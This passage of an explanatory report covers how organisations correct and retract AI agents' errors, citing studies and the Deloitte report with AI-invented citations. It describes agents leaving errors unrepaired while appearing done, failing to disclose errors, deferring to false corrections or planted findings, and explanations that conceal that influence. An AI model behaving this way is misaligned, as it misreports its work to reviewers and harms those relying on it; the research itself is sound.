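| Reject it with a reason | A few minutes, plus a second review | None, unless someone puts the reason where agents will read it |
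| Ask for a new attempt | Seconds, plus a second review | None |
| Change the instruction, entry or tool | Perhaps an hour, once | Every later invoice benefits, or suffers if the change is wrong |

Editing the proposal is enough for a one-off error, such as one caused by a smudged digit. When the cause is likely to recur, the reviewer can edit it so that the supplier gets paid, then report the cause to whoever is responsible for the instruction. If the hospital has already paid the wrong amount, it also has to recover the money.

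Asking an agent to try again takes the reviewer little effort, but the new attempt may succeed only by luck. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* that an agent that simply tries again keeps no lesson, so it is just as likely to fail next time. They had agents analyse their failures and store each lesson in a small add-on to the model. On tasks with mock email, calendars and business services, the share that agents completed in all three separate runs rose from 51.6% to 64.6%. Most offices can't modify their agent's model, so they have to make lasting changes to its instructions, its tools and the shared record.

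Errors return in ordinary work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. After a session with such a problem, the next session on the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Malformed commands and wrong file paths were especially persistent. Tang and colleagues conclude that these problems tend to recur until someone deals with their source, although some projects may just be harder for agents.

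Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The logs did not show when developers quietly fixed the agent's work themselves. Silent edits in an office are also invisible, so neither the agent nor a colleague can learn from them.

### One scientist and five agents

The person who notices an error may not be the one best placed to find its cause. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory's synchrotron, a machine that produces very bright X-rays. One scientist directed a lead agent and four specialist agents for more than 50 hours in total, to map how tiny crystals arrange themselves in thin films. The specialists operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next, and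 produced reports and live charts. The software kept all 4,794 messages, including those between agents.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist's share of the text | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Scientist's share of messages whose main purpose was an idea | 72% | 58% | 58% |
| Scientist's share of all ideas | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
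| Corrections involving more than one participant | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| Errors the scientist noticed first | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Fixes credited to the scientist | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two rows about ideas differ because the lead agent often put ideas into long messages that had another main purpose. In the third session, it proposed 283 ideas but wrote only 42 messages that were mainly about an idea. Of the scientist's ideas, 48 to 61% led to a change in the code, compared with 36 to 45% of the lead agent's. This is weak evidence that the scientist's ideas were better, because the scientist was in charge.

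The scientist often noticed results that made no physical sense. In one case, the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal arrangement, and in another, the analysis reported crystal directions where the data had no valid peak. The agents traced these problems through the code and logs. They also caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. About a third of all corrections only fixed someone's mistaken belief, so nothing needed repair.

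In the clearest example, the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed this. But on a live chart, the scientist saw that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct but had no effect, so the agent that chose the measurement points corrected the program. Moving a few points by hand would have left the fault in place. Similarly, a purchasing manager who sees the new syringe instruction in the file still can't tell from that whether the agent is following it.

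Agents can also make it faster to fix the cause of an error, which gives a reviewer less reason to settle for editing the output. When the scientist made a decision that required new code, an agent typically made its first edit within three or four minutes. The 23 changes that the scientist requested to the running experiment took a median of 22 minutes to reach the first new measurement. Luthra and colleagues say that such changes used to take a few hours each.

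### How far to trust the audit

AI models did most of the audit. Two model raters labelled each message's purpose without seeing who had sent it, and a third settled disagreements. Other passes listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, then linked each correction to the original error, the message where it was first caught and the message that reported the fix. A link counted only if two of three model checkers accepted it.

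The auditing model and the agents were both versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Luthra and colleagues had people and two OpenAI models repeat parts of the work. Two people agreed on the main purpose of only 57% of 60 messages, a sample that deliberately included hard cases, so the scientist's share of idea messages is a rough figure. The findings about corrections are firmer, since the OpenAI models separately accepted 84% and 79% of the 392 correction histories. Among those that both accepted, 58 to 70% of corrections involved more than one participant.

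The study covers one scientist, one instrument and one system of agents. It counts only errors that someone noticed, so it can't show how many the team missed. The scientist made few repairs partly because the agents were there to write the code.

### Whether agents recover from their own errors

The scientist could often describe an odd result and leave the repair to an agent, but this usually failed in *SecondChance*, a test by Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026). They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. Twelve models then took over immediately after each error, with four levels of help. Ten models worked on all three kinds of task and the other two worked on two kinds, for a total of 5,760 runs.

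To recover completely, an agent had to undo the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. In customer service, it also had to meet the customer's request, follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error.

| Help given to the agent | Errors corrected, all models | Complete recoveries, all models | Errors corrected, best model | Complete recoveries, best model |
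|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| The action that was wrong | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| A description of the error and how to repair it | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Telling most models that they had made an error, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference. Some errors could not be undone, and others had no known repair. But even with full guidance on 37 errors that had a known repair, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely only 54% of the time.

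An agent can also finish its task without repairing the error. In tasks involving personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the ordinary test of success left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. A reviewer who rejects a proposal should therefore check whether the new version fixes the specific fault, as well as whether the work looks complete.

Without repair guidance, most agents rarely told the customer about an error. On phone-service errors with a known repair, GPT-6.1-sol did so in 74% of its runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%, even after a notice that there was an error. With repair guidance, six models told the customer more than 60% of the time, but one of them corrected none of the errors. Telling the customer about an error is therefore poor evidence that the agent has corrected it.

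Corrections did not always last, either. Agents with repair guidance later undid 18 of the 168 corrections they had made.

These low rates probably understate what the best agents can do. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, and some were small. The two OpenAI models ran with little or no reasoning. Most runs also began with an error made by a different model. Still, reviewers can easily supply the kind of help that worked best. For the syringe invoice, they could write, "The $2,600 includes last month's balance. Change the payment to $1,800, the charge for this invoice, and leave the other payments alone."

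### How agents respond to right and wrong corrections

Specific feedback helped earlier models too. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem, with hints from another model that had the correct answer. No model made full use of the hints, not even Claude 3.7, which was then among the strongest. But on a set of competition mathematics problems, one model reached 73% accuracy with detailed hints, compared with about 47% when told only that it was wrong.

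Newer models take up feedback better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in 2,000 answers and asked two models to improve them, with and without feedback. The larger model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it, while the smaller one fixed 78% and 43%. On answers from real conversations, the larger model's figures were 89% and 70%, but the automatic scoring of those answers agreed poorly with a human check.

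An AI judge often failed to recognise these improvements. When the larger model had needed feedback to fix a planted error, the judge preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time. An office that uses an AI reviewer to compare two versions should ask it about the specific error, because a general question about quality may lead it to choose the uncorrected version.

Agents may also accept corrections that are wrong. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), a user or an apparently trustworthy source suggested a different answer to a factual question. Half of the suggestions were wrong.

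| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |

Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but also less likely to change its answer when it should have. Telling models not to defer to users also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a model abandons a right answer because a user objects without evidence and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence.

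A reviewer can reduce both problems by naming a source and asking the agent to check it before changing anything. "The contract includes delivery on page 3. Check this, and tell me if I have misread it" works as a correction if the reviewer is right and gives the agent a reason to disagree if not. Letting the agent reason before it answers also helps. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that whether a model corrects itself or gives way after a bare challenge depends on how much it can write before answering.

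A wrong correction does more damage when it becomes an instruction. If the reviewers had the same error rates as the EduPanel experts, most of their objections would be false alarms, so the office should turn an objection into a rule only after confirming it against the sources.

### Correcting what the agent has stored

Some agents keep their own notes between sessions, and a correction made in conversation may never get into those notes. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, had users make questionable claims to agents, then asked related questions in a new session. The agents relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where they had not. In 38.8% of runs, the agents recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

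Editing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but the benefit was modest. It reduced failures from 36.3% to 30.3% in one agent system and from 37.9% to 31.6% in another. A strong instruction against saving such claims reduced failures to the rate in runs where the agent had saved nothing.

Repairing a stored record has a much larger effect when the work depends on that record. *StateWise* (2026) tested agents on 32 sequences of four tasks that they could not complete without the record. When a wrong record was left in place, the agents completed 1% of the last three tasks correctly and safely. When software repaired the record during the first task, they completed 92.7%, about the same as when the record was right from the start.

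A corrected note can become wrong again. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent corrected a location in its notes and later changed it back to a wrong one. Another false claim disappeared from its notes without the agent correcting it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports that one agent system kept outdated values after 27 to 47% of revisions. Marking the old value as wrong should help with this too, since *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems readily incorporate a user's explicit retraction.

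### Checking that the error is gone

After changing the syringe instruction, the office should first rerun the original invoice in a new session, where the agent can't see the reviewer's comments. It should do this several times, because an agent may handle the same invoice differently each time. The reviewer should check the amount in the proposed payment, since a correct instruction file can still produce a wrong result.

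The next step is to test similar invoices, with the right answers written down beforehand:

| Test invoice | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Another syringe invoice with an old balance | The fix works only for the original invoice |
| An invoice with a balance from a different supplier | The new instruction is too narrow |
| An ordinary invoice with the right amount on the last line | The new instruction has broken something that worked |
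| A syringe invoice from a month with a credit balance | The agent still confuses the balance with the charge |

Reviewers then need to watch for the error in real work. If the agent used to misread every syringe invoice with a balance, a few correct ones are good evidence that the fix worked. An intermittent error takes longer to rule out. If the agent got one invoice in four wrong and the fix did nothing, it would still have about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. It would take 11 in a row to bring that chance below 5%, or 59 if the error affected one invoice in 20.

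To notice when an error returns, reviewers have to record the cause of each correction in the same way, even when the edit takes only seconds. If the $2,600 mistake comes back, they should check for an old copy of the instruction, a note the agent saved, or a tool that does not apply the change before they rewrite the instruction again.

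## Retracting what has already been accepted

The purchasing office could fix the syringe instruction in an hour because the right amount was on the invoice. Withdrawing an entry is harder, because other work may already depend on it and the office may have nothing to put in its place.

Suppose that on 30 June the glove buyer discovers that the price list filed with the glove contract belongs to another supplier. Nobody can find the right list, so the $4.10 price is wrong and the correct price is unknown. Since March the hospital has received 12 invoices for 500 boxes each and paid 11. The supplier billed the first at $4.60 a box, lowered it to $4.10 after the agent's query, and has charged $4.10 since. Someone has also used the $4.10 price to calculate an 11% saving on gloves for a half-year report and to budget $82,000 for 20,000 boxes next year. If the right price turns out to be $4.60,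 the hospital has underpaid by $2,750 and next year's gloves will cost $92,000.

### The steps in order

| Step | In the glove case |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop further use | The manager suspends payments for these gloves, including the twelfth invoice |
| 2. Mark the entry as withdrawn, without deleting it | The buyer changes the status of glove price 7 and adds the date and reason |
| 3. Find the dependents | Software follows the links to 12 proposals, 11 payments, the report and the budget |
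| 4. Re-examine each one | A reviewer decides which of them still have enough support |
| 5. Undo or compensate for outside effects | The buyer settles with the supplier what the hospital owes |
| 6. Notify those who relied on it | The finance team learns that the $82,000 is unreliable |
| 7. Confirm that agents no longer use it | A reviewer tests the agent in a new session |

Suspending payments comes first because the other steps may take days, and every glove invoice the agent processes in the meantime adds another item that depends on the withdrawn entry. The buyer keeps that entry, like any replaced version, because the 12 proposals link to it. Kumiho, a memory system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), also keeps old revisions but leaves them out of ordinary searches.

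The office can cancel a message it has not sent, but it can only compensate for one that has already led a supplier to cut its price. A notice saying "Glove price 7 is withdrawn" would mean little to a finance officer who has seen only the $82,000, so the notice should name the budget line.

### Truth maintenance

Some dependents of a retracted item may still stand after they are re-examined. The classic method for deciding which ones do is truth maintenance, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979. The software stores each belief with its justifications, each of which is a list of other beliefs that together support it. A belief stands as long as everything in at least one of its justifications stands. When someone withdraws a belief, the software rechecks the beliefs that cite it, then the beliefs that cite those, and so on until nothing more changes.

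| Belief | Justification | After the buyer withdraws the price |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed price is $4.10 | The price list on file | Falls |
| This invoice matches the agreed price | The invoice shows $4.10, and the agreed price is $4.10 | Falls |
| The hospital should pay this invoice | The invoice matches, and the gloves arrived | Falls |
| The gloves arrived | The signed delivery note | Stands |
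| This supplier is reliable | Either all 12 deliveries were on time, or its last 11 invoices matched | Stands, because of the deliveries |

A belief that falls is unsupported, which is different from false. The invoice may well match the right price once someone finds it.

The support must not be circular. Suppose the record also gave the supplier's reliability as a reason to believe that its invoices match. If the delivery records then proved wrong too, the two beliefs would still support each other, but nothing else would support either. Doyle's method therefore requires a chain of support that ends in something the office accepts independently, such as a signed delivery note.

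The method is all-or-nothing, but many office judgements are matters of degree. A buyer might think punctual deliveries alone are not enough to call a supplier reliable. A person has to decide what is enough when recording the justifications, because the software only applies that decision.

Once the justifications exist, tracing the effects does not require an AI model. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026), which adapts Doyle's method to an organisation's shared record, uses ordinary software to follow the links. The design processes changes in batches, initially every five minutes, so an agent could briefly keep using a withdrawn price, which is another reason to suspend payments first.

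Language models are much less dependable at this. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the winner's priority. The models answered correctly 93.1% of the time when another candidate should now have won, but only 46.7% of the time when the original winner also had the highest score and so was still the right choice. Letting the models reason briefly raised the 46.7% to 74.5%, while instructions to review the remaining evidence helped only slightly. The models were fairly small, and today's best ones may do better. But an agent told that the glove price was wrong could easily discard the supplier's good rating too.

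### What free-text records lack

Truth maintenance requires storing each belief as a separate item, with links to whatever supports it. The links also need to record whether each support is enough alone or whether they work only together. A note that reads "Good supplier, prices as agreed, never late" contains three beliefs and no links, so a reader can't tell whether "good" depends on the prices.

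Running the agent again will not recover the missing links. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) describes a store of linked facts, inferences and summaries that an AI model built from 300 abstracts of cancer papers, 61 of which journals had retracted. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items. A build without the 61 retracted papers differed from the original in only 6,248, so comparing builds could not show what the retractions had changed. The agent has to record what supports each item when it creates the item.

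If the links were never recorded, a person or an agent can search for possible dependents but must then check each result. *TRACE* (2026), a design for memory shared by several agents, first scans for pairs of statements that might conflict, then checks whether the newer one rules out the older. A change of destination can cancel an itinerary, but a later conversation about trains does not, even though the topic is related. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to agents' written memories, also needs a language model to infer how new evidence affects old memories. In the purchasing office, a search for "glove" and "$4.10" would find a harmless note about glove sizes and miss a budget that gives only the $82,000.

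### Retracted trials that stay in use

Medical research provides the best evidence of what happens when nobody has the job of tracing the work that relies on a retracted result. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) followed 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 312 of them in 847 systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials. Of these reviews, 38% came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted.

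Xu and colleagues then recalculated 3,902 of the combined results without the retracted trials.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of results |
|---|---|
| The direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

About four in five results kept their direction and significance, usually because other trials supported them. Results based on few trials were more likely to change. In 5% of the affected analyses, every trial had been retracted, leaving no evidence.

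In 68 of the reviews, removing the retracted trials would largely have changed a conclusion, and 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents used evidence from those reviews. One guideline on nausea after surgery called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established", citing the large amount of data in valid reviews. It drew on a review that compared dizziness between one such drug and a placebo, and all eight trials in that comparison have since been retracted. Some of the 157 documents didn't use the affected result, and others may have had further evidence, so they weren't necessarily all wrong.

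*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews are corrected after a retraction. A journal that retracts a trial has no duty to correct the reviews that used it, and their authors may never hear of the retraction. An office can avoid this by making whoever withdraws an entry responsible for all the work that depends on it until someone has dealt with each piece.

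AI models also often fail to identify retracted articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82 to 88% of them as not retracted, depending on the model. They wrongly classified only 55 of 34,070 sound articles as retracted. The models had no internet access and had to rely on their training. An agent that cites research should instead check each paper against a current list of retractions.

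### Summaries that keep a deleted claim

Copies spread through an agent's memory much as they do through the medical literature. Many memory systems show a model some old memories along with each new conversation and ask it to write new ones. In one test reported in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Any of these memories may paraphrase a fact from an earlier one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that deleting a memory usually removes only the copy the user can see, while summaries based on it remain.

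In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented private code, stored a summary that included it, and deleted the original message. When they asked for the code, the model revealed it in about two thirds of cases. This is unsurprising, because the summary repeated the original messages word for word. Matched agents that had never received the code never produced it.

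A more revealing test stored the code only in separate parts, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62 to 99% of cases. Similarly, if the buyer in the purchasing office deletes "$4.10" everywhere but leaves a budget of $82,000 for 20,000 boxes, an agent can work out the price by dividing.

When Saleh and colleagues removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message, no model recovered the code. The experiment had a complete record of which messages each summary used, which most offices won't have.

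Even a list of sources may not be enough to show whether a summary still has support after a retraction. In Choudhary's store of cancer research, 32.2% of searches returned something that no longer had support after the 61 retractions. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers, as existing systems do, reduced this to 28.0%. Choudhary therefore had the model record, for every item, the groups of sources that would each be enough to support it. An item survives a retraction if at least one of its groups contains no retracted source.

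At first, the model listed the support for each summary as a whole. These lists were wrong about two thirds of the time in the main tests and 41% of the time in a larger follow-up, almost always because a summary stayed in use when it should have been removed. A source that supported one sentence could keep the entire summary in use. When the model listed support for each sentence separately, the lists were right for 100% of the affected sentences in one test and 88% in another. The software could then keep 33 of the 35 affected summaries and remove only their unsupported sentences.

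These figures measure whether the model would still write the same text from the remaining sources, and a person might judge the support differently. A simpler policy also worked well. Deleting every summary that drew on a retracted paper, while trusting the model's records for other items, cut affected searches to 0.4%. An office without sentence-level links should also delete the whole summary and have the agent write a new one from current entries.

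### Old approvals with failed support

A withdrawal can also undermine a check that the agent remembers passing. The withdrawal notice usually names only the item that failed, and the agent may read it weeks before handling anything that depends on that item.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with agents that publish things such as software libraries. In one history, a library passes its checks, and the agent remembers the result. Many conversations later, the user mentions that a security key has been revoked. The library depends on that key through another component, but the user doesn't mention the library. When the user later asks the agent to publish the library, the agent relies on the old result and publishes it.

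An agent that remembered only separate facts published 62% of the items whose support had failed in this way. Wang and colleagues then recorded what each result depended on at the time of the check, and had software mark a result as unsettled when anything it depended on failed. The share fell to 0.3%, and the agent needed 37% fewer checks than if it had rechecked everything. Discarding all remembered results after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than using the recorded dependencies. However, the record has to be complete. When the user explained the dependencies in a different conversation from the check, the agent published 9 to 22% of the affected items. The purchasing agent should therefore record the version of the price in the same step as "this invoice matches".

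### Telling the agent what to use now

Agents may handle a replacement better than a deletion. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested what happens when a user asks for a change in conversation. One memory system, A-MEM, could overwrite its notes but not delete them. Requests to replace a fact succeeded almost everywhere, while most requests to delete one failed. The glove buyer has no new price but can still write a replacement, such as "The price of these gloves is unknown. Do not use $4.10. Send every invoice to the buyer."

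Unlike a withdrawn price, a patient's name may have to be erased everywhere, including from backups, search indexes and change histories. *Forget the Lineage* found that one version of Mem0 copied the text of each deleted memory into its history table.

To check whether the agent has stopped using the price, a reviewer can give it a new glove invoice and, in a separate session, ask how much the hospital should budget for gloves. The budget question may reveal a copy of the price that the invoice does not. The reviewer should read the full replies, because automatic scoring can miss a disclosure. In one test by Saleh and colleagues, the scoring software recorded no successful recoveries for a model that had included the secret code in its replies in 77 of 104 cases, because the code was in a part of the reply that the software didn't read.

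### The report Deloitte reissued

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises job seekers who do not meet the conditions for income support. Its final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist and attributed a quotation to a judge who had never written it.

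Three days before the report was due, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of problems with the footnotes, including broken links in 11 of them. The list, which the department later released, covered links and page numbers but not whether the cited works were real.

Fortune (2025) reports that an outsider, University of Sydney health and welfare law researcher Chris Rudge, alerted the media. According to ESG Post's *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI-generated errors in report*, Rudge found about 20 errors, including an invented book attributed to a Sydney professor, which he called "preposterous". Someone who knew the field could see at once that the book's title was unlikely, which checking page numbers could not have revealed.

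On 22 August a journalist asked the department about several of the references, and the department demanded an answer from Deloitte the same day. Five days later the journalist asked about *Amato v Commonwealth*, a court case about welfare debts. Deloitte had quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, but those paragraphs did not exist. Department staff then checked each citation and marked it "Accurate" or "Review required".

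Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. In a letter released by DEWR, a senior official objected that the department had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code, and that nobody had told the department that AI had caused the errors. The official asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587, and CFO Dive reports that it did.

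Deloitte sent the department a new version on 26 September.

| Part of the report | What Deloitte did |
|---|---|
| Non-existent works in the references | Removed more than a dozen, according to NDTV |
| The invented quotation from the judge | Removed it and revised the summary of the case |
| The description of methods | Added that AI had helped with the technical analysis |
| The findings and recommendations | Kept them all |

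Deloitte also had to reissue a companion document from June, *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, because it cited the same non-existent book. In October the firm's chief executive apologised and, in a letter from Deloitte (2025), accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Keeping the findings may have been right. Deloitte's main conclusion was that the department could not show that the system followed the law. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), the review drew on internal documents, interviews and the system's code, as well as published literature. The report also described three faults that had affected at least 1,326 people, citing the department's public statement. An invented law article could be removed without affecting the main conclusion or the account of these faults. The parts about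 case law and good regulatory practice probably relied more on the literature.

But readers had to take Deloitte's word that the changes affected no findings, because its letter to the department gave that assurance without going through the findings one by one. In the department's checklist, for example, a column headed "Deloitte reference" lists a real article about the office of Australia's information commissioner beside a non-existent article about lessons from social security. Even with a real article in the footnote, the sentence that cites it is sound only if the new article supports it.

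The public notices were also brief. Deloitte's note in the new version mentioned the citations and the court case, but not that AI had probably contributed to the errors. The department's web page (DEWR, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025) mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Someone who had repeated the judge's supposed words would not have learned from the web page that the quotation was invented.

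DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", but did not list them on the page. Anyone who had relied on the September version would have to compare the two files to find out what had changed.

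## How a failure at one point reaches the other

Deloitte's check missed the invented words attributed to a judge in its first report, and anyone who quoted them passed the error on to their own readers. Errors in the record also reach the reviewer, as the mistyped glove price would have done.

### A rule that nobody entered

The hospital requires every price difference on medical equipment, however small, to go to compliance staff. Suppose nobody has entered this rule in the shared record. Each week about 30 invoices for infusion pumps, monitors and similar equipment show a price difference. The agent treats them like any others, so it proposes to pay the small differences and query the large ones. All 30 proposals are wrong in the same way, in addition to the usual 40 errors.

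The reviewers see no rule that these proposals break, so they approve them.

| | Rule entered | Rule missing | Rule missing, review time doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals a week | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Caught in review | 28 | 28 | 36 |
| Missed | 12 | 42 | 34 |

Entering the rule would take a few minutes. Doubling the review time adds 60 hours a week and finds about eight more of the ordinary errors, but none of the 30.

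Reviewers still correct 28 proposals a week, so the office's own figures don't show that their detection rate has fallen from 70% to 40%. The manager would need to know the total number of errors to see the drop.

A missing rule is harder to discover than a wrong price, because a reviewer who doubts a price can open the contract, but one who has never heard of the compliance rule has no reason to look for it. If one of the three reviewers remembers the rule, they will change about ten of these proposals a week while the other two approve 20 just like them. Such inconsistent decisions are a good reason to look for a missing entry. The compliance staff might also notice that they no longer receive any pump invoices.

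### False findings that displace right answers

A bad entry can also make an agent give up a correct judgement. Roy, Rashid and Mia tested this in August 2026 with 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images (*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, 2026). Agents based on four of Anthropic's Claude models first answered from the image alone, then answered again with access to a false finding. In one version, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the agent could choose to call. In the other, a sentence in the conversation attributed the same finding to a radiologist.

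The table covers only the questions that each agent had first answered correctly.

| Model | Gave up the right answer, finding from the tool | Gave up the right answer, finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The word "radiologist" may explain only part of the difference. The agent received the tool's finding as structured data, and only if it asked for it, while the radiologist's supposed finding was given to it in ordinary prose without its asking. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only eight of its 15 cases, so the tool could not have misled it in the other seven. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, which suggests that it largely ignored the tool.

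In most offices, entries in the shared record resemble the radiologist's sentence more than the tool's data, because they are written in prose and carry a person's name. If a buyer wrongly notes that a supplier's new pump is the old model under a new number, an agent that had spotted the mismatch might drop its objection.

The reviewer probably wouldn't be able to tell from the agent's explanation that a false finding had changed its answer. Roy and colleagues had an AI judge read the agents' explanations for their wrong second answers, and it found that almost none mentioned a conflict with the false finding. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally curved diaphragm, which is evidence against over-inflated lungs. After seeing the false finding, it reported that the curve was gone, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Someone who read only the second explanation would think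 the agent had simply examined the image. If a decision matters enough, the office can save the agent's answer before the agent reads the relevant entries, then show the reviewer both answers.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead people too. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Roy and colleagues cite, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

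Telling the agents to verify automated findings against the image seemed to help. With that instruction, Haiku 4.5 gave up 50% of its right answers because of the tool, down from 83%, and Sonnet 5 gave up none. The samples were too small to rule out chance, and the researchers didn't test the instruction on findings attributed to a radiologist.

The whole study was a pilot. Roy and colleagues had planned to use 251 questions, all the models came from one company, and the false findings were the right answers reversed. The more advanced models were misled less by the tool, so newer ones may do better still. They showed much less sign of improvement with the radiologist's sentence, but four models with different settings are too few to establish a trend.

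### Accepted errors that become precedents

An error that gets past review can become input for later work. Suppose a reviewer misses the glove supplier's $60 delivery charge and approves the payment of $2,110. The agent saves the approved invoice as an example. When the next invoice includes the same charge, the agent proposes to pay it and cites the approval. This proposal looks better supported than the first because a person has apparently accepted the charge.

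*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar loop in agents that learn from their own work. An agent writes a general rule from past tasks, follows it in a new task, and writes another rule from the record of that task. In the purchasing office, someone could delete the note "delivery charges are payable", but 20 paid invoices would remain as apparent evidence for it.

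Wang and colleagues compared agents that discarded each rule after one task with agents that kept their rules. The agents that discarded rules had higher success rates in all four comparisons, which covered simulated household tasks and online shopping. The differences were 12 and 28 percentage points with one model but only 3 and 7 points with a stronger one, so the benefit may be small with today's best models.

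These results don't prove that errors were causing more errors, because stored rules can also do harm by being irrelevant. In a separate test on 30 tasks, agents succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. Compared with having no rules, agents completed about five more tasks with correct rules and about one fewer with wrong ones. Rules were usually more likely to be suspect if they were based on records that another suspect rule had influenced, but Wang and colleagues say this association doesn't establish a cause.

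*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) notes that wrong records often get into an agent's memory even when people inspect the agent's work. In the paper's tests, a driving agent that immediately stored its own imperfect routes did worse than one whose memory held the correct routes.

### A simple model of error growth

A small model can show when such errors die out and when they build up. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured all of its quantities in a real office.

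Let *q* be the share of this week's proposals that are wrong. Reviewers find a share *s* of these, so (1 − *s*)*q* escape. The office retracts a share *r* of the escaped errors before agents reuse them, which leaves (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)*q* in the record. If each of these causes *g* new errors next week, and a share *b* of proposals goes wrong for fresh reasons, then

*q*(next) = *b* + *g*(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)*q*

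On average, each current error leads to *g*(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) new errors. If this number is below 1, each round of copies is smaller than the last, and the error rate settles at *b* / [1 − *g*(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)]. If it is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising.

Suppose 4% of proposals go wrong for fresh reasons and each reused error causes two more.

| Detection rate | Retracted before reuse | New errors per error | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 5 | Long run |
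|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 0.6 | 4% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 10% |
| 40% | None | 1.2 | 4% | 8.8% | 29.8% | Keeps growing |
| 40% | Half | 0.6 | 4% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 10% |

In the first case, the office gets 100 wrong proposals a week instead of 40, and the reviewers miss 30 instead of 12, although they are as good as before.

In the second case, the formula gives an impossible error rate of more than 100% in the tenth week. The approximation fails earlier, because two bad precedents can affect the same invoice, which can only be wrong once. If new errors fall on invoices at random and the model allows for these overlaps, the rate levels off at about 42%. The same adjustment lowers the 10% in the other two cases only to about 9%.

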